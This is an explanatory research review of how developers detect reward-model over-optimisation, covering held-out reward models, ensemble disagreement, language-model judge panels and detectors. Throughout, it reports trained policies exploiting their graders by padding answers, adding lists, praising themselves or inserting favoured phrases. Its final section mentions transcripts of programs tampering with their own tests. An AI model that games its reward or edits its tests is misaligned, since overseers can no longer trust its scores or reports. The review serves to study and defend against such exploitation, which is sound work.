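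Ma and colleagues call the benchmark a faithful predictor, partly because it scores 0.92 for best-of-n on another measure, NDCG, which weights the top of the ranking heavily. The benchmark put the right reward model first, which nearly guarantees a high NDCG. The value would still have been 0.90 if the other five had been in exactly the reverse order. The paper's narrow confidence intervals describe each reward model's benchmark accuracy, so they don't reduce the uncertainty from comparing only six models. The benchmark did rank the six better than two older personalised tests, whose rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

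The PPO results look unstable as well. The policy trained with Skywork 8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society. The judge had agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs were built to differ sharply on the user's criteria, and two answers from a small policy will often differ much less.

### Rejecting reward models before a run

Kim and colleagues' results best support using such tests to screen out weak reward models. The two reward models with the lowest average scores on pairs of varied answers also produced the two weakest PPO policies for each starting model. Malik and colleagues likewise found that test scores roughly predicted PPO results among weak reward models, before those results levelled off.

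Screening can still keep bad reward models and reject good ones. If a developer had discarded the three of Frick and colleagues' nine reward models that were least accurate on human votes, they would have removed two of the four that failed to improve the policy, but also OffsetBias, which produced the fourth-best policy. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the obvious reward model to reject was one of the two best choices. A developer could reduce the risk of these errors by testing on several answers per prompt from the intended policy and other models, and by rejecting a reward model only when it does badly on more than one kind of test.

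For best-of-n, a test done beforehand can also set a stopping point, because deployment selects from the same kind of answers that were graded in the test. The test needs gold scores for those answers and must cover the values of n that the developer plans to use.

Reinforcement learning has no such fixed pool of answers, and even a test that follows selection up to n = 1,024 covers less than 6 nats. To decide when to stop, the developer needs measurements of the answers the policy produces during the run.

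## Held-out reward models and ensemble disagreement

During training, a developer can score the policy's answers with a second reward model that isn't used to train it. Both scores should rise if the answers are getting better, but the second should lag behind or fall if the policy is exploiting the first model's mistakes. The check needs no new labels and little compute beyond running the second model on answers the policy has already written. It relies on the two models making different mistakes.

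### Two reward models from one dataset

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in another, each trained against a reward model of its own size. To make the reward models' scores comparable, they subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out examples from its scores.

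The two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the training model's average score was higher than the test model's. Bai and colleagues describe the policy beyond this point as over-optimised, but gold reward can keep rising while the gap widens, as in case B of the invented run. They used the split because human comparisons of successive checkpoints are slow and expensive. They give no human curve for these runs, so we can't tell whether the scores diverged before or after gold reward peaked.

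They also limited answers in this experiment to 32 tokens, compared with 128 elsewhere in the project. With that limit, a policy can't gain much by writing longer answers, which is one of the most common ways to exploit a reward model. Without the limit, the scores might have diverged sooner.

Bai and colleagues conclude that larger reward models are more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter one, and larger test models separated strong policies from weak ones more clearly. Both findings rely on a large reward model to evaluate the policies. The second might also partly reflect the scale of the scores, since subtracting the average doesn't give two models' scores the same spread.

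Splitting the comparisons in half to train two reward models lowers each model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, according to a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data. But the two models must score the same answers. Later in the project, crowdworkers compared checkpoints of another policy and saw far less improvement than the reward model had predicted. A good part of that discrepancy disappeared when the researchers scored the crowdworkers' own conversations instead of responses to the training prompts, so some of the apparent over-optimisation came from the change of prompts.

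Holding out human comparisons is a different check from holding out a reward model. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers set aside 1,000 examples from each batch of human annotations to test their reward models. They call reward-model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the final model's performance, and expect gains in accuracy to improve that performance directly, other things being equal. Unlike a comparison with a second reward model, this test checks the reward model against human judgments, but it has the limits of accuracy tests described earlier.

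### How much of the gap a second model shows

The regressional model described earlier, with normally distributed errors independent of quality, extends to two reward models. Each reward model's error has variance s² and is the sum of two independent parts, one common to both models and one private. If r is the correlation between the two errors, the common part has variance rs² and the private part has variance (1 − r)s².

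When a policy or a best-of-n rule selects for the first model's score, the gain consists of quality, common error and private error in proportion to their variances. The second model's score rises with the quality and with the common error, so it misses only the private error:

visible gap / true proxy-gold gap = 1 − r

For example, suppose quality and error each have a variance of 1, and r = 0.8. When the proxy score rises by 1 point, the second model's score rises by 0.9 and the gold score by 0.5. The developer sees a gap of 0.1, a fifth of the true gap of 0.5.

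A developer who knew r could calculate the true gap by dividing the visible gap by 1 − r. But a small error in r can change the result a lot. With a visible gap of 0.1 on a proxy gain of 1, half the gain is real if r is 0.8, and none of it is real if r is 0.9. Estimating r requires gold ratings of the kind of answers the policy now gives.

The visible gap in this model also appears at the start of training, although gold reward never falls. A rule that stopped training as soon as the gap appeared would always stop too early.

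### What the two models have in common

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much of the overlap comes from pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The copies at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

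The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences were clearer under best-of-n selection. The model that selected the answers scored them highest, and models with different pretraining from it scored them significantly lower than models with the same pretraining. Given the same 16 summaries or assistant replies, two models with different pretraining picked different winners more than half the time.

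A second reward model fine-tuned from the same pretrained model is a weak check for over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues' two models shared their pretraining data, so the split test may have understated the problem.

Sharing preference data also makes a held-out reward model less independent of the models it checks. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained policies with a larger T5 reward model fine-tuned on the same preferences, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those preferences. The larger T5 model was much more accurate than the reward models it was checking, at 79.5% on summaries. Yet by PaLM 2's evaluations, further optimisation made the policy worse in more cases. The T5 model's high accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't make it an independent check, though PaLM 2 has biases of its own and there are no human ratings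 to settle which evaluator was right.

### What an ensemble's agreement can hide

An ensemble extends the check to several reward models. The developer can use their average score as the reward and treat the spread around it as a sign of uncertainty. The common error survives averaging in full, while the private errors partly cancel. For k models,

error variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

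Ensemble disagreement contains only the private errors, because an error common to every member moves all the scores together. If disagreement is the sample variance of the k scores (with divisor k − 1), then

expected disagreement = s²(1 − r)

The table applies these formulas to five reward models. Its last column, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), gives the number of reward models with independent errors whose average would be as reliable as the average of these five.

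| Error correlation r | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20s² | 1.00s² | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60s² | 0.50s² | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84s² | 0.20s² | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.96s² | 0.05s² | 1.0 |

Disagreement is greatest in the row where the average is most reliable. At r = 0.8, a developer who wrongly treated the five scores as independent would estimate the standard error of their average as √(0.2s²/5), or 0.2s. The true standard error is about 0.92s, more than four times as large. Adding more models barely helps, since even an unlimited number would leave an error variance of 0.8s².

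Disagreement between ensemble members could still warn of over-optimisation during a run. If the policy drifts towards outputs on which all the models are unreliable, the errors specific to each model and the errors they share may grow together, so rising disagreement would signal rising shared error. This fails when optimisation finds answers that every member overrates.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several habits of this kind in policies trained on ensembles whose members had different pretraining. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were formatted as lists. After training on the ensemble, the share rose to roughly 50%, and it was about the same for policies trained on three of the five members alone. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, the policies wrote shorter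 summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but underestimate it far from the data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Every member may well have learned to give a small reward for extra length, because the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. The paper reports no human ratings of these policies, so the harm done by each habit is uncertain. It does establish that a policy can move a long way from the preference data without the ensemble detecting it.

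### Guarantees from covariance

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, build a theory of search on the same arithmetic. (They divide by k when calculating disagreement, so the r = 0.8 row would show 0.16s² instead of 0.20s².) They prove that a common error cannot be detected from the members' scores alone, because adding any amount to an answer's assumed quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If five reward models each score one answer two points above another, the gap could be entirely real or entirely a shared error.

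They then bound what search can do with the error. An ensemble picks the highest-scoring of K answers. If the error of its average has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2v log K)

plus any constant error that applies to every answer to that prompt. With r = 0.8 and K = 1,000, the bound is 3.41s for five reward models and 3.72s for one. Four more models lower it by only 8%. A companion result limits how far the winner's true quality can fall short of the best of the K answers, on average, to twice the same expression.

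Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K with normal errors, for which the bounds must hold. The bounds held, but the average shortfall in quality between the winner and the best available answer never exceeded 12% of its limit, so the bounds are too loose to locate a peak. The shortfall can also grow while the winner keeps getting better.

To use the bound, a developer has to estimate v, which requires an outside measure of quality. If that measure has random errors with variance τ², they can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble, and they add τ² to the estimate. In one simulation, the true value of v was 0.625, but the estimate from a noisy measure was 1.626. Comparing the ensemble with two measures whose errors were independent gave an estimate of 0.623.

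Independent measures are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, a developer could therefore reach different verdicts on the same policy depending on which model they used to monitor it.

Their estimates for real ensembles have the same weakness. A panel of four reward models from three families was worth only about 1.5 independent ones, judged against a held-out Llama-based model. Noise in that model would make the panel's errors look more alike than they are, so the true figure may be higher. (Panels of frontier language models acting as judges also lose much of their nominal size this way.)

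School maths allows a cleaner test because the answers can be checked. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify an upper limit on v using 80 problems, with two sampled answers to each. The estimated variance had a median of 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the resulting guarantee was no tighter than the limits of the scoring scale. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so they would need about 100,000 pairs of answers to reduce it to the size of the estimate.

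The ensemble itself helped somewhat. Selecting from 32 answers by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting by a single model's score (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so these figures may not apply to a stronger model.

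For reinforcement learning, the guarantee requires the errors to stay within the same limits after the policy has adapted to earlier scores. Optimisation pressure makes this doubtful, and Afrin and Shihab exclude training in which the condition fails. The bound is better suited to best-of-n.

### Disagreement as a penalty

Most work on ensembles uses disagreement to change the reward rather than to detect over-optimisation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues did this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a synthetic setup with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. They compared three rewards: the members' average score, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance.

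With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, all three rewards raised the final gold score above that of a typical single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. With noisy labels, the plain average still led to over-optimisation, but the gold score did not decline under the two cautious rewards.

With PPO, the cautious rewards reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

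Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. Scores from their larger T5 judge still fell for many ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and for ensembles of small models with different pretraining. The choice of gold model may explain part of the difference, since Coste and colleagues used theirs both to supply the labels and to evaluate the results.

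Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use disagreement to adjust the KL penalty, so that the policy is penalised more for favouring answers whose scores are uncertain. They trained ten reward models identically on the same data and still got a wide range of scores for one short answer about who created Superman. In their main ensemble test, they trained 80 GPT-2 policies with the adjusted penalty and 80 without it, and the policies trained with it varied less in quality from run to run. Their theory treats the reward model's error as random noise that averages zero and is independent from one answer to the next, so it leaves out mistakes that all ten models share.

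Once disagreement affects the reward, it is no longer an independent check. Coste and colleagues tracked the variance within their ensemble during PPO. With noisy labels, it rose to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy trained on the ensemble's average reward, but by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The small rise shows that the policy had learned to avoid answers on which the members differed. Variance does not reveal answers that all the members overrated, and gold scores could still fall under the penalised reward without a KL penalty.

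A developer who wants both a training penalty and a way to monitor over-optimisation can keep one reward model out of the ensemble. Coste and colleagues found that four members performed almost as well as five, while three did noticeably worse. A developer with five reward models could therefore train the policy against four and monitor it with the fifth, with little loss in performance. The fifth should preferably differ from the others in both pretraining and preference data.

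### False alarms, thresholds and lead time

Disagreement between reward models rises during training. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak.

Part of that fall may be harmless. As a policy settles on one way of answering, its five answers to a prompt become more alike, so small errors can reorder them. Suppose the error variance stays at 1 with r = 0.8 while the variance in quality shrinks from 1 to 0.2. The correlation between two models' scores then drops from 0.90 to 0.83, although neither model has become less reliable. Bai and colleagues saw a related effect when their reward models were less accurate on pairs where both answers scored highly. An alarm based on ranking could therefore go off because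 the policy had become consistently good.

The variance of the scores avoids this problem but has others. The constants that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined can differ between models and between prompts, which inflates the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt would also remove the constants.

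A fixed threshold on ensemble variance is unlikely to carry over between projects. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the variance started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones, so a limit chosen for the clean ensemble might have stopped the noisy run at the first step. The relative rise was more consistent, with variance increasing nearly threefold with clean labels and 2.5-fold with noisy ones. Two curves are too few to set a rule, and variance may also rise when a policy starts producing a new and better kind of answer. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which ensemble uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's actual error.

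Best-of-n sampling could supply a baseline for a held-out reward model. Before training, the developer would use the proxy reward model to select the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers from the starting policy, and record how far the held-out model's score lags behind the proxy's. If the gap grew faster than this during training for the same proxy gain, that would suggest something beyond the usual effect of selecting for noise in the proxy's scores. None of these studies tried such a rule, and it would still miss errors that both models share.

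An alarm also has to come in time. Its lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the peak in gold reward. In the invented run, an alarm at step 300 would be 100 steps late in case A and 100 steps early in case B. Measuring lead time requires a gold curve from the same run. False alarms have to be counted in runs where the gold reward never falls, and even if an alarm did not go off in any of 20 such runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate would be about 14%.

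Coste and colleagues came closest to measuring a lead time, since they had both the variance and the gold score for PPO runs. They discuss how much the variance rose but not whether it rose before the gold score peaked. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked agreement between reward models through training but judged policies only at the end of each run, so their curves don't give a lead time either. Bai and colleagues had no gold curve to compare with the split test.

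Even a late alarm has some value if the developer has saved checkpoints, because it narrows the search to a few that human raters can compare directly.

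## Held-out language-model judges in rubric-based training

In rubric-based training, a language-model judge marks each answer against a written list of criteria, usually a different list for every prompt, and the marks add up to the reward. Developers use it for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for a desirable property and negative for a fault. The reward is

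R = (weights of desirable criteria met + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) / (sizes of all the weights)

Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for a correct dose, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and −2 for a false claim. An answer with the right dose, no advice about doctors and no false claims earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

This reward can fail because the judge marks a criterion wrongly or because the rubric leaves out something important. To catch marking errors, researchers now often have a stronger judge mark the same answers outside the training loop. The stronger judge is usually too expensive to use in training. In one project described below, it cost 20 times as much per input token as the training judge, which had to mark 16 answers to every prompt. Because both judges apply the same criteria, researchers can trace a disagreement to a single criterion,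 which they can't do with two reward-model scores.

### Weak and strong training judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared two training judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study done at the data company Scale AI. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical questions and on science questions, once with each judge. They also used a reference panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

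Every 25 steps, the researchers had the training judge and the panel mark answers to 300 test prompts in each field. They looked at the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

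For example, suppose the judge newly credits five criteria, weighted 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The panel unanimously rejects the criterion with weight 3 and one with weight 1, and splits two to one on another. The rate is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%, because a split decision doesn't count as a rejection.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. The training judge's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With the strong judge, the two rewards stayed close, and the exploitation rate remained between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. When medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained with the weak judge, their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave their answers higher scores overall.

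The rate is the share of new credits that are incorrect, so it can rise even if the policy gains no more incorrect credits than before. If a policy gains 60 correct and 40 incorrect credits in one interval, the rate is 40%. If real progress then slows and it gains 20 correct and 40 incorrect credits, the rate is 67%. The rate also leaves out criteria that the answers used to meet and no longer do, so a developer needs the panel's reward itself to locate a peak. In the weak medical run, this reward rose from 0.246 to about 0.379 in the middle of training and ended at 0.360, so the policy kept most of its gain.

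Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 of the cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit, then sorted the explanations. In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some, such as one that gave two examples when the criterion asked for three. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out, such as the required reason for a recommendation. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

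In a separate check, GPT-4.1 marked the medical policies' answers to 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by doctors.

| Training step | HealthBench, weak training judge | HealthBench, strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of its gain by these figures, though the paper gives 25%. With the strong judge, the score levelled off. This supports the panel's account because both the criteria and the grader were new. But the grader is another language model, and each condition has only one training run.

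### How far the panel can be trusted

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 pass-or-fail decisions in each field. They used macro-F1, which scores a judge separately on passes and fails, then averages the two scores.

| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
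| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Rejection by the whole panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The experts' decisions confirm that the weak judge is worse, but not that the panel is better than the strong judge. The panel rejects 15% to 28% of the strong judge's new credits, and either could be wrong in those cases. The claim that exploitation continues under the strong judge is therefore much less secure than the result for the weak one.

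The last row also suggests that the panel members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each have an accuracy of 80% with independent errors, and passes and fails are equally common. All three would reject only 51% of the true fails, and unanimous rejection would have a macro-F1 of about 74. The actual figure is about the same as for a single member, as expected if their errors largely overlap. The correlated-error calculation for reward models applies here too, so judges from three model families may not make independent errors. The experts marked answers by older GPT-4 models to different prompts, so the panel may be more or less accurate on answers from a heavily trained policy.

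### What the rubric leaves out

A stronger judge can't correct for a missing criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against its starting model, both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

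| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, while under 9% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. Adding material was the easiest way to score higher, and the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics, so this explanation is untested.

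The comparison without the rubric wasn't neutral, however, because the instructions told the judges to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The instructions also tied the factual score to the number of false claims, so a longer answer could lose points even if its share of false claims was no higher. In a separate analysis of this run, answers that met more of the presence criteria contained more false claims, but the share of false claims hardly changed. Length may therefore also explain part of the drop in factual correctness.

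On HealthBench prompts, where answers became only two thirds longer, the panel preferred the starting model in 57% of the comparisons with a clear winner. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. People might weigh completeness against length differently, but none were asked to judge the answers. If doctors preferred the starting model on the original medical prompts as strongly as the panel did, about two dozen comparisons would be enough to detect that preference.

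### The self-internalisation gap

Marking every criterion with three frontier models at each checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own answers. (Detectors that read a model's internal vectors need deeper access.)

They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and measured how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

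Δ = average of [ℓ(y | prompt) − ℓ(y | prompt, rubric)]

Here y is an answer the policy generates with the rubric in context, and ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.85 without the rubric and −0.60 with it, Δ is −0.25, and a typical token is about 1.28 times as likely with the rubric. On average Δ can't exceed zero, apart from sampling error and the effect of averaging by length. −Δ estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and without it.

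A policy that can see the rubric writes answers that satisfy it. In the weak medical run, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. Δ moves towards zero as long as the policy is learning to do without the rubric what it can already do with it. If training starts to favour answers that only fool the judge, the ordinary answers stop approaching the rubric-guided ones, and Δ stalls or falls.

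In all four main runs, Δ tracked the panel's reward, with within-run correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Both peaked in the middle of training with the weak judge and rose until near the end with the strong judge. Δ always peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it. Longer answers don't explain the pattern, because length grew most in the weak-judge runs, where Δ stalled.

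These figures are less precise than they sound. Two curves that both rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly whether or not their peaks match. The runs lasted about 475 steps, so a window of 100 steps on either side of a mid-training peak covers roughly two fifths of a run. In the weak medical run, the panel's reward was almost the same at steps 250 and 350, so the true position of the peak is uncertain. In the 32-billion-parameter run, Δ peaked at step 325, while the panel's reward was highest at the last checkpoint, step 400, but stopping at step 325 would have lost little reward. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the highest Δ lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward (out of 100), compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for the checkpoint with the highest training reward.

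The validation covers four main runs and two larger policies and uses the panel as the standard, so the evidence for Δ can be no more reliable than the panel's judgements. Δ also needs a good rubric. In the strong medical run, Δ kept improving to the end and would have given a developer no warning that the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the starting model to the trained one.

### Can a fixed bias make two judges diverge?

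In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. This team shares one author with Mahmoud's and is separate from Yang, Cui and colleagues, who studied which answer pairs to label. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the policy's answers on a benchmark outside the training data, either the hard part of HealthBench or ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

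The score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%, widening the gap between them from 29 to 44 points. On science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited over 40% of criteria that Claude rejected, while Claude credited at most 2.5% of criteria that GPT-4o-mini rejected.

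Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single criterion is always worth exploiting. With half of the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter policies scored 2 points higher on medicine and 7 points higher on science late in training. The peak score was almost unchanged on medicine and rose by about 2 points on science, so the method mainly reduces the decline after the peak, and a developer who could stop training at the peak would need it less.

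On medicine, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 26.2% with this method and 23.2% without it. A second run with the method scored 23.1%, so the improvement may not be reliable.

Yang and colleagues rely on the judges' curves moving apart. They don't interpret the size of the gap, since either judge could be too strict or too lenient. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove this divergence. This is true of a constant offset, because a judge that marks every answer 10 points too high moves its whole curve up by 10 points without changing its shape.

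But a judge can apply the same biased rule throughout training and still produce an error that grows. Suppose a judge adds b points to any answer with a certain feature, such as a bulleted summary. If a share f of the answers has the feature, the judge's average is

average score = true quality + b × f

The bias b is fixed, but f changes as the policy learns. The invented figures below show two consequences. In case 1, the training judge adds 0.2 for the feature and the outside judge subtracts 0.1. In case 2, both add 0.2.

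| | Answers with the feature | True quality | Training judge | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, early | 10% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Case 1, late | 90% | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Case 2, early | 10% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Case 2, late | 90% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In case 1, the curves diverge and the outside judge's score falls, although quality never changes. In case 2, quality falls but both scores rise. A fixed bias can therefore both create and hide the divergence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that their test can't rule out errors that change with the policy's answers. This acknowledgement contradicts the stronger claim.

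The size of the fall helps show how serious the problem is. Since f can't change by more than 1, a single bias of this kind can lower the outside score by at most b. For such a bias to explain the whole fall on science, the judge would have to deduct more than 21 points for a feature that went from absent to universal. That seems unlikely, especially as the late science answers were full of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit. On medicine, the average score late in training was only 3 points below the peak, which a small penalty for such formatting could account for.

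A developer can estimate b directly by adding the suspect feature to early answers without changing their content, then having the outside judge score both versions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used edited answers this way to find biases in reward models.

### Judges with a bias added on purpose

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced this kind of divergence deliberately. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge marks the answer against the rubric and a second checks for a chosen feature. The reward is the first judge's score, plus 0.5 if the feature is present. The features were particular words, a friendly closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format.

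The bonus stays fixed at 0.5, but the average gap between the biased and clean scores is the bonus times the share of answers with the feature. If that share rises from 10% to 60%, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.30. A fixed bias therefore makes the two score curves diverge in real training runs.

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy in eight settings, combining each feature with an instruction-following dataset and with HealthBench. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of them. It never adopted friendly closings in the instruction-following runs or the three-part format in the HealthBench runs, perhaps because it rarely produced them there initially. A policy can't be rewarded for a feature it never produces, so a run without exploitation doesn't show that the judge is sound.

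Because they knew what to look for, they could date the start of each exploit to the first step at which the gap passed a threshold and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. They repeated this with 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the most frequent result. The onsets ranged from step 68 for friendly closings on HealthBench to step 478 for self-praise on instruction following. Features that already tended to appear in good answers spread sooner. The three-part format spread gradually, and its onset varied from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds.

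An onset of this kind isn't a peak in quality. On HealthBench, the starting policy scored 42.8 and a policy trained with the clean judge scored 47.4. The policies that learned the favoured words and the friendly closings scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they ended slightly better than they began but lost much of the possible gain. The self-praising policy dropped to 36.1. Stopping at the onset might have been too early in some runs, as in case B of the invented run at the start of this report. The clean judge is also a language model with unknown biases, so the only error with a known answer is the one the researchers added.

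### Finding the onset from training logs

Wang and colleagues used the known onsets to test a detection agent, a language model that can search training logs and run code on them. The agent can read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores at each step, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, and measures how common that shortcut is at different steps to narrow down when it began.

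The best version was off by 20 steps on average across the six runs, and most of that error came from the gradual three-part format. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 steps, without comparing steps or running code, missed three of the six exploits, and showing it the scores didn't help. The agent cost about 5 cents per run, so a developer could afford to use one alongside an outside judge.

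These exploits were probably easier to find than natural ones, because each run had a single added bias worth up to half of the rubric score, and most of the shortcuts left obvious traces in the wording. The main comparison includes only runs in which an exploit occurred, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognise exploitation across a wider range of tasks. They combined eleven public datasets, with examples ranging from padded writing to programs that tamper with their own tests. In the main experiment, six general-purpose models with no special training judged 5,021 transcripts from six of these datasets.

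A detector's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen exploit a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean transcript, so guessing gives 0.5. The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, averaged 0.962. Its AUROC was 0.878 on the two datasets of long transcripts in which an agent uses tools, compared with 0.978 on the others. The four strongest detectors with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on those two datasets. The datasets also differ in length, labelling and type of exploit, so the cause is unclear.

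Training a detector helped unevenly. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth:

| Dataset left out of training | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT (agents with tools) | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE (agents with tools) | 0.716 | 0.742 |
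| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 |

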